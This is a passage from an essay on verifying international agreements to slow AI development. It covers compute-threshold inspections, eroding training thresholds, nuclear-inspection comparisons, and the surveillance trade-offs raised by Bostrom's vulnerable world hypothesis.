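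In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) tried to judge what kinds of verification would work under pessimistic assumptions, such as that developers could train large models across many small data centres and that algorithms would improve quickly. They concluded that nobody could verify compliance with rules on data-centre computing today, but that five years of serious effort could make it possible. They were much less hopeful about AI-enabled weapons, which move around and which armies keep secret, so a verified slowdown of general AI might do little to limit drones.

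These forecasts are uncertain. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), which draws on 18 expert interviews, warns that researchers have not yet examined many of the practical questions in detail.

### When inspection helps an attacker

Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that countries seldom agree to limit weapons, even when an agreement would save them all money, mainly because inspections can expose more than cheating. A country could remove others' fear that it will cheat by letting in enough inspectors, but the inspections have to reveal enough to catch cheating without revealing so much that they help the other side win a war.

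Suppose a country would gain 10 by cheating on an agreement undetected and lose 20 if its rival caught it. It will comply only if the chance of detection is above one in three. Satellites and spies alone would catch it 20 percent of the time, so it would cheat. Inspectors would raise the chance to 60 percent, but they would also learn where the country's defences were weak. If peace is worth 4 to the rival, and an attack is worth 3 without that information and 6 with it, the rival would attack after inspecting. The agreement therefore fails in both cases. A narrower inspection could save it by catching 40 percent of cheating while raising the value of an attack only to 3.5, which is still less than the value of peace.

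After the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq obstructed the most intrusive weapons inspections. Coe and Vaynman find that Iraq did this because it expected the United States to use the inspections to help overthrow Saddam Hussein, not because it had weapons to hide. The obstruction kept other countries suspicious and contributed to the 2003 invasion. Between the world wars, Britain also resisted inspections that might have exposed its military weaknesses. The 1922 limits on battleships were more successful because spies could check whether countries complied.

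In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe apply similar reasoning to AGI and place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control. Civilian and military AI look alike, so inspectors would have to examine them closely. But AI is becoming part of so many industries and weapons that these inspections would expose many secrets. They therefore propose a "cartel" of leading states and companies that would make military AI easier to recognise, for example by running it on separate hardware. This would need less inspection, but it wouldn't slow AI development.

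Their objection is strongest against rules about what AI may be used for. A cap on training would apply to a hospital and an air force alike, so inspectors wouldn't have to tell the two apart. But the inspectors would still learn a lot. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, points out that records of chip use could reveal how quickly a country can mobilise its computers and where its bottlenecks are. He fears a vicious circle in which a country restricts access because it fears spying, which makes its rivals more doubtful and leads them to demand more access.

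Even with better technology, governments have to decide how much doubt about compliance they will accept. In early 1963, Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year to check a ban on all nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Both numbers were political judgements. The two sides failed to agree on a complete ban, and the treaty they signed that year left out underground tests, which were the ones that required inspectors.

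### Checks that keep secrets

The best hope of escaping this trade-off is to let computers do the inspecting. Harack and colleagues describe a scheme in which equipment in a data centre produces a short code from each piece of data it handles. The code doesn't reveal the data, but different data would produce a different code. Later, the developer brings the original data to a neutral data centre that both countries built and guard together. Computers there confirm that the data match the codes, check the training run against the rules, and report only the result.

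Some of the technology for checking a slowdown without mass surveillance already exists. *AI Verification* (Harack, 2026) describes a demonstration by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and a nonprofit called OpenMined. Each side could inspect the code that would run on its private data, and nobody had to show the data to anyone else. The method relies on security features in recent AI chips, which companies designed for commercial customers. Harack warns that a government with the hacking skills of the United States or China might be able to break them.

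Governments could add new security features to chips, but neither side could fully check a finished advanced chip without destroying it. Simpler devices on the data centre's network would be easier for both to trust. Harack and colleagues think engineers might develop these within months, although nobody knows how much it would cost to install them everywhere.

Scher and colleagues' draft would expose much more, because it would give inspectors supervised access to the code and data behind any training run above 10²² operations. American companies would be very reluctant to show these to Chinese officials.

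### How nuclear inspections compare

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons. According to Scher and colleagues, it monitors more than 700 facilities, using over 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals. This monitoring intrudes on the people who run a nuclear plant but hardly affects anyone else. The inspectors measure uranium and look for broken seals, and they have no reason to read the public's messages.

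Vaynman and Volpe think countries accepted these inspections because a nuclear power plant reveals little about the rest of a country's armed forces. The IAEA also does most of its work in countries without nuclear weapons, whereas an AI agreement would require the two strongest rivals to inspect each other. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to inspect each other's missile sites in 1987, but missile bases were separate from civilian industry.

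Even nuclear inspectors have had to become more intrusive. After the Gulf War, they discovered that Iraq had run a secret weapons programme alongside its declared facilities. In 1997 the IAEA approved a protocol that lets inspectors look for undeclared material and interview site operators.

Nuclear inspectors have one great advantage over AI inspectors, because the physics of a bomb doesn't change. For decades, the IAEA has used 25 kilograms of uranium-235 as its benchmark for how much highly enriched uranium a country would need to make a bomb. By contrast, the number of operations needed to train an AI model of a given ability falls every year.

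### A threshold that erodes

Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that, as algorithms improve, training a system of a given capability takes a third as many operations each year as the year before. Suppose a dangerous system would take 10²⁶ operations to train today. It will take 10²⁴, a hundredth as many, after t years, where 3ᵗ = 100, so t is ln 100 ÷ ln 3, or about 4.2 years. If efficiency improved sixfold a year instead, the same drop would take ln 100 ÷ ln 6, or about 2.6 years.

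The table shows what this would mean for inspectors. It assumes that training lasts 100 days, that H100 chips run at half their maximum speed, and that they keep their 2025 price.

| Operations | H100 chips | Cost of the chips | Years until this is enough (threefold) | Years until this is enough (sixfold) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ | 12,000 | $370 million | 0 | 0 |
| 10²⁴ | 120 | $3.7 million | 4.2 | 2.6 |
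| 1.4 × 10²³ | 16 | $500,000 | 6.0 | 3.7 |
| 8.5 × 10²¹ | 1 | $31,000 | 8.5 | 5.2 |

At first, inspectors would look for sites that intelligence agencies can probably find already. About four years later, they would look for a room of chips that a small company could afford. A country with 1.2 million of these chips could divide them into at most 100 groups of 12,000, but 10,000 groups of 120. After six years, a group small enough to go undeclared under the draft would be sufficient.

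The bottom row is probably too pessimistic, because a single chip can't hold a very large model and some improvements may help only large training runs. But chips also get better, and progress can be sudden. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the necessary operations about sevenfold on its own.

Governments could lower the threshold every year to keep up. Inspections would then spread from a few companies to universities and start-ups, and eventually to people's homes. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor home computers and think it would be wrong to try.

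### From chips to researchers and users

They would rather stop algorithms from improving. Their draft restricts research that would make general AI more capable or cheaper to train, but allows research on specific applications such as drug discovery. If this slowed efficiency gains to 1.5-fold a year, the fall from 10²⁶ to 10²⁴ operations would take about 11 years instead of four.

Verifying the ban on algorithm research starts to become surveillance of people, because a researcher can work out a better algorithm on paper and inspectors can't detect that by counting chips. The draft suggests that American and Chinese officials interview researchers, keep track of where they work, and place auditors in some organisations.

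How intrusive checks on people with AI expertise would be depends on how many people they covered. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers, and that about 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences. Millions or tens of millions know the basics. Open checks on 5,000 people, with a right of appeal, might resemble the vetting that governments already do for secret work. Similar checks on tens of millions would be mass surveillance. Even a small programme could spread fear well beyond the people it targeted, as the China Initiative did among scientists of Chinese descent.

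Harack and colleagues consider checks on personnel too unreliable to support an agreement on their own. Paying researchers to do something else might work better. In 1994 several governments set up a centre that gave former Soviet weapons scientists peaceful work, to make them less tempted to sell what they knew.

Users might also come under surveillance. If a finished model can do AI research, someone could use it to find better algorithms without training anything large, so inspectors would have to know what people were asking it to do. Scher and colleagues wrote that the models existing in August 2025 did not obviously seem capable enough for this to be a serious problem. That is harder to believe now that AI engineering relies so much on coding agents. The longer governments wait, the more an agreement would have to cover the use of AI as well as its training.

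Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments could abuse these powers, but argue that the current path is worse because it could leave perhaps one to ten people in control of a superintelligence. This is a good reply if superintelligence is close and its developers can control it. If it is decades away, people would have to put up with the monitoring for a long time before it prevented anything. The draft also puts a council of two governments in charge, at least initially, and one of them already runs an extensive surveillance state.

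### The vulnerable world hypothesis

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Nick Bostrom considers how far surveillance might have to go if a technology could destroy civilisation. He compares inventing to drawing balls from an urn. Most drawn so far have been beneficial or mixed, but one might be black, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. For example, suppose anyone could have made a nuclear bomb by heating sand in a microwave oven. Even if hardly anybody wanted to use one, a few people among billions would.

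The hypothesis is that continued technological progress will eventually make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless we leave what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states can't reliably stop individuals from doing terrible things, and no global authority can reliably make states cooperate. People also have such varied motives that some would cause a disaster if they could.

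If individuals could use a technology capable of destroying civilisation, Bostrom thinks survival might require near-total surveillance. He imagines everyone wearing a tag with cameras and microphones. AI would analyse the recordings and alert officers to anything suspicious. He doesn't recommend building this now, and he recognises that a tyrant could misuse it, but he thinks it could be better than the end of civilisation.

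Critics object that measures to prevent one catastrophe could cause another. The economist Bryan Caplan argued in *The Totalitarian Threat* (2008) that a lasting totalitarian world government would be a disaster, and that attempts to prevent other disasters could make such a government more likely. The economist Robin Hanson has warned that a single world government could make a fatal mistake, with no rival governments left to avoid it.

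Surveillance might not work. If one person in a million wanted to destroy the world, there would be about 8,000 such people, and a system that stopped 99.9 percent of them would still miss eight. Narayanan and Kapoor, who want to make society more resilient to AI, would presumably doubt that "black balls", technologies that by default destroy the civilization that invents them, are so likely.

Bostrom also discusses dangers that only powerful states could cause. States could deal with these by governing each other better, without watching ordinary people. Superintelligence seems to be a danger of this kind for now, because building it would probably take enormous data centres. If training became cheap enough for anyone to do at home, superintelligence would be more like the bomb made in a microwave.

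### When a slowdown would need less surveillance than a race

A race also involves surveillance. Governments already track chips, vet laboratory staff and spy on foreign developers, and they would probably do more of all three if they thought superintelligence was close. A slowdown would be less intrusive than a race if it replaced some of this surveillance with inspections of a limited number of sites.

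To check a slowdown without mass surveillance, governments would have to agree to it while dangerous training still needed thousands of chips, and match its length to what inspectors could check. A pause of three or four years might need little more than inspections of large data centres. A halt of several decades would need either much slower progress in algorithms or much more monitoring of people. Supporters of a long halt should therefore say how they would limit that monitoring, and supporters of a short one should say what they expect to achieve before it ends.

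The agreement would also have to make each side less afraid of the other. If both still expected cheating, they would spy as much as before, and inspections would add to the surveillance. The risk would be greatest near the end of a race, when Tan's model suggests the weaker side might learn from an inspection that it was about to lose.

Daley considers a more modest agreement, in which countries would declare large training runs in advance but could still carry them out under monitoring. Countries might accept this more easily because it sets no limit on what anyone may build. But a country that expected a decisive lead would have little reason to warn its rivals. The agreement would also slow AI development only if the warnings made governments less anxious to hurry.

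Each country would need laws that kept the inspectors' information away from its police and intelligence agencies. A register of chips doesn't have to include the names of the people who use them, and auditors don't need researchers' private messages to look for banned research. Without such limits, a government could use the treaty as an excuse to collect information it wanted for other reasons.
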